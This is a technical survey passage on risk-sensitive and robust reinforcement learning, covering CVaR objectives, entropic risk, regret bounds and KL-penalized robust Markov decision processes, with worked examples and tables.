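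Their algorithm, OCE-VI, resembles ICVaR-RM, but its bonus is proportional to |u(−g)|/√n when g steps remain. The table shows |u(−g)| for g = 10. Its last column shows the slope of u at −10, which is the largest factor by which nature can multiply the probability of a next state if the values of the next states differ by up to 10.

| Functional | u(t) | Size of bonus | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
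| Mean | t | 10 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | min(t, 0)/α | 50 | 5 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 1 | t − θt², constant for t above 1/(2θ) | 110 | 21 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | (1 − e^{−βt})/β | 22,025 | 22,026 |

A more risk-averse learner thus explores more. Xu and colleagues call the third functional mean-variance, but because u stays constant after its peak, it is the monotone version that Maccheroni and co-authors proposed. For next-state values between 0 and H, the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if θ is at most 1/(2H).

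The regret is at most of order

S√(AM) · sum over h of |u(−(H − h))| · √( u′(−(H − 1)) · … · u′(−(H − h + 1)) ),

up to logarithms, where the product is 1 for h = 1. The slopes in the product are the largest factors for the steps before h. For CVaR, each is 1/α, so the product gives essentially the same exponential factor as in the bound of Du and colleagues, with a smaller power of H if α is below about 0.38. For entropic risk, the product contributes the factor e^{βH²/4}, the kind of factor that the exponential Bellman equation removes. Other functionals have no such equation.

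Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which for CVaR is H√(SAHM/α). It matches the upper bound's dependence on M and A but lacks its exponential factor in H. A bonus based on the estimated variance, which helped with entropic risk, does not help in their proof. For ordinary rewards, the variances at successive steps add up to the variance of the total, which keeps their sum small, but the quantities that u produces do not add up this way.

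### Too many states for a table

These algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state and action. With more states, a learner can instead describe each state by a list of features and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*, adapt temporal-difference learning to this setting. Ordinary temporal-difference learning adjusts a state's estimated value after each transition toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. They prove that their risk-averse versions converge with probability one and test them on a transportation problem. However, long-run convergence does not imply a regret bound, and it can be slow. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) reports poor results for such methods on its test problem and attributes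 them to highly random outcomes in some states.

A risk functional makes it harder to learn from single transitions. Averaging many sampled next-state values approximates their mean, but averaging the CVaR of each sample gives the same result, because the CVaR of a single sample is the sample itself. For CVaR, the formula with b solves this problem but adds a quantity to optimize for every state and action.

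Ruszczyński and Zhang change the functional instead. In each step, their learner draws N possible next states, applies a functional to this batch, and continues from one of the N states at random. The objective is the expected result over batches, which is a coherent functional that the learner can estimate without bias. For example, if N = 2 and the functional takes the lower of the two values, a next state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a value of 0.81. The learner needs a simulator or some other way to sample several transitions from the same state.

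They assume that the risk of every transition is a mixture of d unknown coherent functionals with known weights. For N of at least 2, the regret is at most of order d^{3/2}·H·N^{H−1}·√M, up to logarithms. The factor N^{H−1} comes from a sum,

1 + c + c² + … + c^{H−1},

where c is the most that nature can multiply the probability of a next state, and c = N for the lowest of N values. For 20 steps, the sum is 20 for the mean and about a million for the lower of two values. Another option is to subtract from the mean a fraction κ of the average shortfall below it. Then c is at most 1 + κ, and for κ = 0.1 the sum is at most 57. The bound is thus manageable for long episodes only if each step adds little risk aversion.

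### The same values with different data

If we take P as the reference model and give every state and action its credal set from the dual formula, we get a crisp Markov hypothesis. The reward that a policy guarantees per episode under this hypothesis is its nested value, so V* is the same in both theories. The two regrets are

nested regret = sum over m of (V* − V(π_m)), with all transitions drawn from P,

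infra-Bayesian regret = M·V* − min over nature of E[total reward in M episodes].

The first formula uses V(π_m) as the learner's reward, whatever reward it actually receives, as in the bandit with arms A and B. If treatment 2 has the side effects, a learner that always chooses treatment 1 has a nested regret of 0.5 per patient, but if the outcomes follow P, it scores on average 0.46 per patient above the infra-Bayesian target.

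Under the hypothesis, the expected reward in every episode is at least V(π_m), whatever nature does. A bound on the sum of V* − V(π_m) that held for every behavior of nature would therefore also bound infra-Bayesian regret. Du et al. and Xu et al. prove their bounds only for a nature that always draws from P, because their estimates rely on the observed frequencies approaching P.

If nature does deviate, these learners can apply the pessimism twice. Suppose α = 0.2 and one action leads to a state worth 1 with reference probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while another always leads to a state worth 0.4. The first action is better because it guarantees an expected value of 0.5. If nature always uses the worst distribution in the set, the first action leads to each of its two states with probability 0.5. The learner observes the bad state with frequency 0.5, uses this frequency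 to estimate P, and calculates a CVaR of 0. It then settles on the second action and loses 0.1 per episode relative to the guarantee, so its infra-Bayesian regret grows linearly. A learner that allows for nature's deviations, like that of Appel and Kosoy, would instead treat the observed frequencies as one of the distributions that the hypothesis permits.

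## CVaR of an episode's total reward

The static objective applies CVaR once, to the episode's total reward. It suits problems such as medical treatment, where a patient usually cares about the outcome of the whole treatment, not the risk at each stage. The best policy for this objective may have to remember rewards from earlier in the episode, so the meaning of a regret bound depends on whether the comparator policy is allowed to remember them.

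### Remembering the first reward

Suppose an episode has two steps and α = 0.6. In the first step, the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, it chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The state in the second step does not include the first reward.

| Policy | Mean of the total | CVaR of the total, α = 0.6 |
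|---|---|---|
| Always take 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.567 |
| Always gamble | 1.0 | 0.583 |
| Gamble after 1, take 0.4 after 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Gamble after 0, take 0.4 after 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Under the last policy, the total reward is 0 in a quarter of episodes, 1 in a quarter and 1.4 in half. The worst 60% contain every episode that began with 0 and a fifth of those that began with 1, so the CVaR is (0.25·0 + 0.25·1 + 0.1·1.4)/0.6 = 0.65. After a first reward of 0, all outcomes count equally, so the agent should take the gamble, which has the higher mean. After a 1, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts, so the agent should avoid the risk of getting nothing more.

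An agent that ignores the first reward can always gamble, always take 0.4, or randomize between the two. As in the CVaR bandit, randomizing doesn't help, so the highest CVaR such an agent can reach is 0.583.

A learner that always gambles has zero regret against the best policy that ignores the first reward, but against the best policy overall it loses 0.067 per episode, or 667 over 10,000 episodes. So a learner can meet a regret bound of order √M against the weaker comparator and still have linear regret against the stronger one. A learner that finds the best policy overall would have negative regret against the weaker comparator.

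Whether a policy counts as ignoring the past also depends on how one describes the environment. Regret bounds for the mean usually compare the learner with Markov policies, which use only the current state and the step number. If the second step had separate states for "received 0" and "received 1", the best policy in the table would be Markov, although the environment would be the same. The description doesn't matter here if the criterion is the mean, because always gambling is best under both descriptions.

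The agent has to commit to the best policy. After a first reward of 0, the gamble alone has a CVaR of only 0.167, so an agent that reconsidered then would take the sure 0.4. An agent that maximizes the nested CVaR always takes the 0.4, and its total reward has a CVaR of 0.567.

### The reward still owed

The formula with b makes it possible to find the best plan without searching through all histories. If X is the total reward, the highest CVaR of any policy is

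CVaR* = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E_π[max(b − X, 0)] }.

Here b is a threshold, and the shortfall max(b − X, 0) is the amount by which the total reward X falls below it. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimize the mean shortfall at the end of the episode.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that it is enough to add one number to the state. This number is the reward still owed, which starts at b and falls by each reward that the agent receives. Let W_h(s, c) be the lowest expected shortfall from step h onward, in state s with c still owed. Then

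W_h(s, c) = min over a of E[W_{h+1}(s′, c − r)], with W_{H+1}(s, c) = max(c, 0).

In the example, if the agent still needs a reward of c in the second step, taking the sure 0.4 leaves a shortfall of max(c − 0.4, 0). The gamble leaves an expected shortfall of c/2 for c between 0 and 1, and c − 0.5 for larger c. The sure reward is better if c is between 0 and 0.8, and the gamble is better above that.

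| Threshold b | After a 0 | After a 1 | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | take 0.4 | either | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | gamble | either | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| 1.4 | gamble | take 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1.8 | gamble | either | 0.85 | 0.383 |

The best threshold is 1.4. To reach it, the agent still needs 1.4 after a first reward of 0 and 0.4 after a first reward of 1, and it chooses its next action based on that amount.

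The final shortfall depends on earlier rewards only through the amount still owed, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Two histories that reach the same state at the same step with the same amount owed therefore leave the agent with the same problem. The enlarged process is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses only the current state, the amount owed and the step. Wang and colleagues prove that, for episodes of fixed length, no policy with access to the full history does better.

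*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) extends this to every objective that is a weighted average of the quantiles of the total. The argument replaces a policy that uses the full history with one that averages its choices over histories with the same state and, as printed, a total no higher than the current one. In the example, the averaged policy would gamble half the time after a 1, and its CVaR would be 0.583 instead of 0.65. If the average includes only histories with the same state and exactly the same total, the probabilities of all final totals stay the same, and the argument works for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total.

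### Which functionals need no extra state

Entropic risk needs no such addition to the state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study planning that works backwards through the original states and picks the best action in each one according to a given functional. They prove that, among functionals that change continuously with the distribution of the total reward, this method is always exact only for the mean, for entropic risk (including its risk-seeking version), and for functionals that rank all distributions in the same way as one of these. This holds even if the algorithm stores the entire distribution of future rewards for each state and action.

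The proof uses the fact that the functional must have both the independence property, which we met with entropic risk, and the translation property, meaning that adding the same sure reward to two distributions never reverses their order. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous functional with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function. The translation property then leaves only linear and exponential utility functions.

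CVaR has the translation property because it is cash-additive, but it lacks the independence property. The expected shortfall for a fixed threshold has the independence property because it is the expectation of a function of the total, but it lacks the translation property. Adding a sure reward can reverse its ranking, since the gamble is better when 1.4 is owed and the sure 0.4 is better when 0.4 is owed. Keeping track of the amount owed solves this problem. Marthe and colleagues note that enlarging the state like this does not contradict their theorem, but that the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice.

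Working backwards can still estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy. If an algorithm approximates each distribution by N quantiles and rewards are between 0 and 1, Marthe and colleagues bound the error by H²/(2Nα). With H = 20 steps, α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the estimate is off by at most 1, where the total reward can be as high as 20.

### A decomposition that fails

The dual formula suggests another number the agent could track, which is how much of the factor 1/α nature has left. Nature has a single factor of 1/α for the whole episode, so if it uses part of this factor in the first step, only the rest is available later.

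In the example, nature's worst response to the best policy raises the probability of a first reward of 0 from 0.5 to 0.833. This is the largest increase allowed, a factor of 1/0.6, so the agent's risk level after a 0 is 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean. A first reward of 1 becomes a third as likely, so nature can still make outcomes after it up to five times as likely, and the risk level there is 0.2. The CVaR is 0.833·0.5 + 0.167·1.4 = 0.65, as before.

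Pflug and Pichler proved that this works for any fixed policy. If the first transition leads to state s with probability p_s, and nature changes this probability to ζ_s, then

CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ_s ζ_s · CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(X given s),

where ζ_s may be at most p_s/α. Yinlam Chow and co-authors used the formula to look for the best policy in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). They proposed choosing the best action separately for every state and every risk level, which puts the maximum over actions inside the minimum over ζ. The risk level is always between 0 and 1, so an algorithm can divide its range into a grid, and the method became popular.

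Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the dynamic programming decomposition can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and the episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 the agent receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The CVaR of the total reward is 0 if the agent takes the sure 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best possible value is 0.

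The decomposition gives 4. Let ζ be the probability that nature assigns to state 1. If the agent could see ζ before acting, it would take the sure 0 when ζ is below 0.6, for a value of 10 − 10ζ, and gamble when ζ is above 0.6, for a value of 90ζ − 50. Nature minimizes the agent's value by choosing ζ = 0.6, where both expressions equal 4. But no policy attains this value, because ζ exists only in the formula and the agent never sees it. At ζ = 0.6 the two actions in state 1 are equally good, so an algorithm that uses the decomposition may choose the gamble, whose true value is −14.

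In the correct order, the agent chooses a policy and nature then responds with the ζ that is worst for that policy. Reversing the order can only help the agent. The formula with b avoids this problem because it maximizes over both the policy and the threshold, and two maximizations can be done in either order. In the earlier two-step example, the decomposition happens to give the correct 0.65, so tests on a few small problems can easily miss the error.

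Hau and colleagues find that a similar decomposition does work for value at risk, a quantile of the total reward. The decomposition maximizes over nature's weights instead of minimizing. They also study entropic value at risk, whose credal set contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) at most −ln α. An earlier decomposition of entropic value at risk fails even for a fixed policy.

According to Hau and colleagues, the mistake also affects several later algorithms, including the Bayesian learner of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, which extended the decomposition to uncertainty about the MDP without a proof. Wang and colleagues still call the 2015 method provably optimal in their review of earlier work, but their own algorithm uses the threshold. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) is also about the limits of such methods.

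### Regret against every policy

The regret is again the sum over episodes of the gap between the best value, here CVaR*, and the value of the learner's policy. Bastani and colleagues, who gave the first regret bound for this problem, and Wang and colleagues both take CVaR* to be the best value of any policy, including policies that use the full history. A learner that always gambles in the example therefore has linear regret under both definitions. Some policy that keeps track of the amount owed is at least as good as every other policy, so a learner can compete with all policies while searching only among those that keep track of this amount.

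The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward in every remaining step. For each state and action, it reduces the estimated probability of every real next state by a margin of error and assigns the probability it removes to the imaginary state. It then plays the best policy for this optimistic MDP. As the learner gathers data, the margins shrink and the imaginary state receives less probability. The analysis assumes that the learner can compute the best policy for any given MDP.

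The algorithm of Wang and colleagues, CVaR-UCBVI, works with the shortfall. It assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
2. Working backwards, it estimates the expected shortfall for every state, action and amount owed, and subtracts a bonus for uncertainty.
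3. It picks the threshold b with the highest value of b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α, and plays the corresponding policy.

As with entropic risk, subtracting the bonus makes the estimate optimistic. The enlarged state space can be huge, but it doesn't slow learning. The transition probabilities don't depend on the amount owed, so each observed transition improves the estimates for every amount.

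The table shows the leading terms of the bounds, without constants and logarithms, for total rewards between 0 and 1. The last column gives the factor in front of √M for 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05.

| Result | Leading term | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHM)/α | 2,828 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | √(SAHM)/α | 283 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, variance-based bonus | √(SAM)/α | 89 |
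| The same, for continuous totals | √(SAM/α) | 20 |

Bastani and colleagues also have to estimate the rewards, which they say accounts for one factor of √S in their bound.

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAM/α). Their proof uses a tree of choices in which only the last step gives a reward, so the problem is a CVaR bandit with one arm for each path through the tree. Since there are no earlier rewards to remember, the bound also holds against the weaker comparator that ignores past rewards.

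### Totals that are not continuous

The result in the last row of the table originally required the total reward to have a density above some minimum under every policy. This excludes all problems with finitely many possible totals, including the examples above. The proof used the density to show that the learner's threshold is close to the α-quantile, where the variance of the shortfall is at most α, as in the bandit. Wang and colleagues left open whether the condition is necessary.

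Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, shows that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without it. The proof does not need to know where the quantile is. A threshold of 0 has no shortfall, so its value is 0, and the threshold b that the learner picks must have an estimated value of at least 0. It follows that

estimated shortfall ≤ α·b ≤ α.

The shortfall is between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its mean. The variance is therefore at most α plus the error in the estimated shortfall, and this error becomes negligible as the learner gathers data.

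Chen illustrates the difficulty with a single reward that is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. Every threshold from 0 to 1 is optimal, so the learner's threshold need not converge. But even at the threshold b = 1, the variance of the shortfall is only α(1 − α).

The full bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

√(SAM/α) + (SAH·M^(1/4) + S²AH)/α.

With the numbers from the table, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound M after about 120,000 episodes, and its first term becomes the largest only after about 1.6 billion episodes. Chen points out that the result does not establish the best rate when α shrinks as M grows.

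Wang and colleagues make CVaR-UCBVI computable by rounding rewards up to a grid with spacing η, which adds at most MHη/α to the regret. With their choice of η = 1/√M, this bound is H√M/α, which grows as fast in M as the main term, although they describe it as lower-order. Setting η = 1/M would reduce it to H/α, but their estimated running time would then grow like M³ instead of M².

### A reduction for other functionals

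The same approach works for the optimized certainty equivalents that Xu and colleagues applied at every step, because these are also defined by maximizing over a threshold b. In the static version, the agent receives a single reward of u(X − b) at the end of the episode and again has to remember only the amount owed.

Wang, Liang, Kallus and Sun turned this into a general reduction in a 2024 preprint. As Chen describes it, their method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the enlarged MDP. The algorithm must have small regret, and for every threshold b it must give an estimate of the optimal value that is not too low. The learner picks the threshold that maximizes b plus this estimate. For CVaR, the regret is at most 1/α times that of the ordinary algorithm, if the estimates are never too low. The comparator is the best policy in the enlarged MDP, which for CVaR is as good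 as any policy that uses the full history.

The sharpest CVaR bound from this reduction again required continuous total rewards. Chen removes that condition here too, but does not claim that the argument works for every u.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same definition of regret for a learner that gets comparisons between episodes, where some of the comparisons are corrupted. Each comparison is against the same fixed episode. Measuring rewards relative to that episode lowers every policy's CVaR by the same constant, so the gaps between policies, and therefore the regret, stay the same.

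### Adding up episodes or pooling them

These bounds add up one CVaR gap per episode, so they don't measure the CVaR of all the learner's episodes pooled together. Suppose α = 0.2 and the learner alternates between a policy that always gives a total of 0.5 and one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0.5, so if no policy does better, the regret is zero. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner gets about 50 totals of 0, 500 of 0.5 and 450 of 1. The worst 200 are the zeros and 150 of the 0.5s, so the pooled CVaR is about 0.375.

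Pooling mixes the episodes' distributions, and the CVaR of a mixture is at most the average of its components' CVaRs. A bound on M times the gap between CVaR* and the pooled CVaR therefore also bounds the sum of the individual episodes' gaps, but the reverse does not hold. The difference is small if the learner eventually uses the same best policy almost all the time. With totals between 0 and 1, each episode in which it uses another policy adds at most 1/α to the pooled loss.

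For a single patient, the CVaR of that patient's own treatment seems to be the right measure. A hospital that reports the average result of the worst-off fifth of its patients would care about the pooled CVaR.

The distinction also matters when extracting one good policy from a learner with low regret. Wang and colleagues suggest a uniform mixture of all the policies the learner has played. If this means drawing one of them at random and keeping it, the expected gap is the regret divided by M. If it means drawing again in every episode, the result is the pooled CVaR, which in the example is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

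One can also apply CVaR to the regret of an entire run. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a learner whose environment is drawn from a prior, and looks at the average regret in the worst fraction δ of cases. For δ below 1/4 and enough episodes, every learner faces some prior for which this average is at least

(H − 1)/(2√6) · √(AM·ln(1/(4δ))).

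Going from the worst 1% of runs to the worst 0.1% raises this lower bound by about 31%. The same change in α makes Wang and colleagues' lower bound for the CVaR of a single episode's total reward 3.2 times as large. The difference is plausible because a learner can learn about an episode's worst outcomes only when they occur, while the regret of a whole run averages over many episodes.

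## KL-penalized robust Markov decision processes

In the robust MDP that corresponds to nested CVaR, nature can choose only transition distributions in a credal set, and it can choose any of them without penalty. In a KL-penalized robust MDP, nature can replace the reference law P at every step with any distribution Q over next states that assigns zero probability wherever P does, but doing so adds a penalty of KL(Q‖P)/β to the decision-maker's value. When β is large, the penalty is small, so the decision-maker has to be cautious. Because the penalties are finite and vary with Q, the hypothesis is non-crisp.

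### The Bellman equation

The value of a state under the best policy is

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + min over Q of [ E_Q[V_{h+1}(s′)] + KL(Q‖P)/β ] },

where P is the reference distribution for state s and action a. To solve the inner minimization, let Z = E_P[exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′))] and let Q* be the distribution that gives s′ the probability P(s′)·exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′))/Z. Writing out the logarithms shows that for every Q,

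E_Q[V_{h+1}(s′)] + KL(Q‖P)/β = −(1/β)·ln Z + KL(Q‖Q*)/β.

The first term on the right does not depend on Q, and the second is zero only if Q = Q*. Nature therefore picks Q*, and

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) − (1/β)·ln E_P[exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′))] }.

This is the Bellman equation for entropic risk.

The machine from the discussion of entropic risk, which is damaged if it fails to pay in the first step, shows what nature does. With β = 1:

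| Situation | Chance of no reward under P | Chance under Q* |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.1 | 0.324 |
| Second step, intact | 0.1 | 0.232 |
| Second step, damaged | 0.5 | 0.731 |

Under P, an intact machine is equally likely to fail in either step. Nature raises the probability of failure more in the first step, because a failure then also lowers the expected second reward. The expected total reward falls from 1.76 to 1.28, and the penalties add 0.27 on average, which gives the entropic value of 1.555.

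The expected penalties over an episode add up to KL(Q‖P)/β, where Q and P are distributions over whole episodes. The total penalty is therefore the same whether nature chooses Q at the start or builds it step by step. This also explains why the static and nested objectives coincide for entropic risk. With discounting, later penalties have less weight, so the sum is no longer a KL divergence and only the nested objective corresponds to the model.

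### Multiplier preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this criterion into macroeconomics in 2001. Their decision-maker, for instance a central bank, has a model of the economy and worries that it is slightly wrong. Economists call preferences based on this criterion multiplier preferences. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* quotes Hansen and co-authors, who describe nature's malevolence as the decision-maker's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for a larger class, variational preferences, which allow any convex penalty and include credal sets as the case where the penalty is zero or infinite.

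Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that Savage's sure-thing principle singles out the KL penalty within that class. Under this principle, a choice between two plans cannot depend on what happens in events where the plans agree. The independence property of entropic risk expresses the same idea. One consequence is that, for bets on events without known probabilities, multiplier preferences lead to the same choices as maximizing expected utility with an exponential utility function. The choices can differ once gambles with known odds are added, because nature cannot change those odds.

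Takayuki Osogami extended the connection to MDPs in 2012 by showing that maximizing an expected exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a KL penalty. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves an equivalence for discounted problems and every convex risk measure, with the penalty given by the measure's dual formula. In the paper's model, nature may change its distributions over time, but this gives it no advantage, and a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

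Their model also treats the odds of the agent's randomization as known. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin between an action that leads to a state worth 0 and one that leads to a state worth 1. Zhang and colleagues apply the risk functional after the toss, so the policy is worth 0.5, ignoring discounting. Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures also apply it to the toss, so the policy is worth 0.38 for entropic risk with β = 1. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

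### A ball or a penalty

Most robust MDPs use a ball instead of a penalty. Nature may pick any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ without penalty, and no other Q. A ball is a credal set, so it gives a crisp hypothesis. The ball and the penalty respond differently to the size of the reward. Suppose an action gives reward r with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A ball with ρ = 0.0734 and a penalty with β = 1 lead nature to the same Q when r = 1, but not for other values of r.

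| Payment | Value, ball | Chance of 0, ball | Value, penalty | Chance of 0, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.841 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 7.68 | 0.232 | 2.30 | 0.9996 |

The two also promise different things. By the definition of the penalized value, a policy π earns an expected total reward of at least

V(π) − KL(Q‖P)/β

in an environment where whole episodes follow Q. The guarantee gets weaker as the environment moves away from the reference model. A ball guarantees the same amount everywhere inside it and nothing outside.

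For a single decision, every ball has a matching penalty. If ρ_β(X) is the entropic value of a reward X, then for every Q in the ball

ρ_β(X) ≤ E_Q[X] + KL(Q‖P)/β ≤ E_Q[X] + ρ/β.

So ρ_β(X) − ρ/β never exceeds the ball's value. It equals that value when β is such that Q* lies exactly on the edge of the ball. The ball's value is therefore the maximum of ρ_β(X) − ρ/β over β, and an agent facing a ball in effect maximizes this expression over actions and β together. At the best pair, the action must have the highest entropic value for that β, since ρ/β is the same for all actions. It is then also the best action under the penalty, although the two values differ by ρ/β. (If the ball is large enough for nature to make the worst outcome certain, β can be infinite.)

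The reverse does not always hold. Suppose something goes wrong with probability 0.1, and let β = 4.

| Action | Reward normally | Reward if something goes wrong | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Hedge | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The hedge is the best action under the penalty, but not under any ball. A ball lets nature raise the probability of trouble to the same q for every action. If q is at most 1/3, the gamble is worth at least 0.67, more than the hedge ever pays. If q is larger, the hedge is worth less than 0.6. Under the penalty, nature raises q to 0.86 for the gamble but only to 0.17 for the hedge, because trouble lowers the hedge's payoff less.

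With several states, a single β may not reproduce the ball's policy. With ρ = 0.2, nature can raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.33. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure 0.7 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9. In state 2, it chooses between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9. Under the ball, the gambles are worth 0.67 and 6.7, so the agent takes the sure reward in state 1 and gambles in state 2. Under a penalty, it prefers the sure reward in state 1 only if β is at least 2.5, and it gambles in state 2 only if β is at most 0.34.

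Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, prove that for every ball there is a penalty parameter with the same optimal value from a given starting distribution, and vice versa. However, the ball and the penalty can still have different optimal policies. If the agent starts in either state with equal probability, the ball's value is 3.69, and a penalty with β ≈ 0.296 gives the same value, but the penalty's best policy gambles in both states. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, call the exact relation between the two parameters an open problem. For KL, the relation must depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ball's best policy unchanged but divides the matching β by ten.

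### Learning from a fixed dataset

The minimum over Q in the Bellman equation turned into an expectation under P. This works for other divergences too. If the penalty is λ·D_f(Q‖P), where D_f is the mean under P of a convex function f of the density of Q, the inner minimum equals

max over η of { η − λ·E_P[f*((η − V(s′))/λ)] },

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, and λ plays the role of 1/β. With f(t) = (t − 1)², known as the χ² case, this is the monotone mean-variance score with θ = 1/(4λ), applied at every step. A learner can therefore work out nature's response from samples of P alone.

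Zhang and colleagues do this with a fixed dataset of N transitions, in which the next states come from P. Their algorithm, RFZI, uses regression to learn Z(s, a) = E_P[exp(−βV(s′))] and takes a logarithm only when it needs a value. This avoids estimating the logarithm of an expectation directly, which is difficult with one next state per sample. Apart from approximation errors, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order

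C · e^{β/(1−γ)} / (β(1−γ)²) · √(ln|F| / N),

where F is the set of candidate functions for Z. The factor e^{β/(1−γ)}/β is smallest at β = 1 − γ. For γ = 0.95, it is 54 there and 485 million at β = 1.

The constant C measures data coverage as the largest factor by which any policy, under any transition law close to P, can visit a state–action pair more often than the dataset does. The dataset must cover more than the state–action pairs likely under P, because the value depends on states to which nature would steer the process. Zhang and colleagues count only laws whose KL divergence from P is at most β. Nature can choose a law farther from P, since the penalty for a transition can be as large as 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value. Panaganti and colleagues use the corresponding limit of β/(1−γ) in their coverage assumption.

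The offline algorithm RPQ covers a range of divergences, including KL and χ². Most of these have no closed form like the one for KL, so the learner needs an η for every state and action. RPQ fits a single function g(s, a) that gives η for each pair, then fits the values in a second regression. For KL, its guarantee is about as good as RFZI's.

### Learning from a simulator or a single run

Yang and colleagues adapt Q-learning, which keeps one running value estimate per state and action and never stores the transition probabilities. When the uncertainty set is a ball, the gradients used to adjust the dual variables can be arbitrarily large, so the usual convergence proofs fail. They use a fixed penalty instead because it avoids this problem.

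In the first setting, the learner can sample a next state for any state and action from a simulator that follows P. In the χ² case, reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If the learner instead estimates P first and then solves the estimated model, halving the error takes only four times as much data, but the learner must store the whole model.

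In their second setting, the data come from one long run of a fixed policy under P. The error after t steps is of order t^(−1/3), and the bound is proportional to 1/d³, where d is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest state–action pair. The factor 1/d³ is 8,000 if 20 pairs occur equally often, and a billion if the rarest pair occurs once in 1,000 steps. In an experiment with ten states and two actions, the estimates were also worse when the fixed policy rarely chose one of the actions. Yang and colleagues left open whether efficient learning is possible when the data-collecting policy changes with the current estimates.

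### Learning from the learner's own episodes

Panaganti and colleagues allow such changes in their second algorithm, HyTQ, which combines a fixed dataset with new episodes that the learner collects by repeatedly running its current policy under P. The fixed dataset then only has to cover what the best robust policy visits under P. The sum of the gaps to the best value over K rounds grows like √K.

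This result holds only for total variation, where moving probability m from one state to another adds λm to the value. If nature can always send the process to a state worth 0, as HyTQ's analysis assumes, it does so whenever the next state is worth more than λ. The penalized value is then E_P[min(V(s′), λ)], which is easy to estimate. For other divergences, Panaganti and colleagues report that the same approach leads to a factor exponential in the episode length. Avoiding this factor with their current analysis would require samples from the worst-case law.

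*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) does not use a fixed dataset. Its learner, ORBIT, collects its own data by exploring the reference environment, and achieves sublinear regret in penalized value for total variation, KL and χ². The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(C_vr·K) over K episodes, where C_vr measures how much more often a state is visited under nature's choices than under P.

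The paper presents its regret bounds as the first sublinear ones for online learning in penalized robust MDPs. For KL, however, the problem is equivalent to one with entropic risk, so the 2020 bounds of Fei and colleagues already covered it. Nature's worst-case law makes no episode more than e^{βH} times as likely as under P, so C_vr is at most e^{βH}. The square root of this bound is e^{βH/2}, which matches the exponential factor in the sharpest entropic bounds.

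*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies an optimistic learner in large problems where every transition distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions with known weights. Nature may change each of the d distributions at a penalty, but not the weights. With a KL penalty, the learner needs only d entropic values per step, which it averages using the weights. *ORVIT* (2025) studies the corresponding online problem with balls, including KL balls, in place of the penalty, and proves a sublinear regret bound and a nearly matching lower bound.

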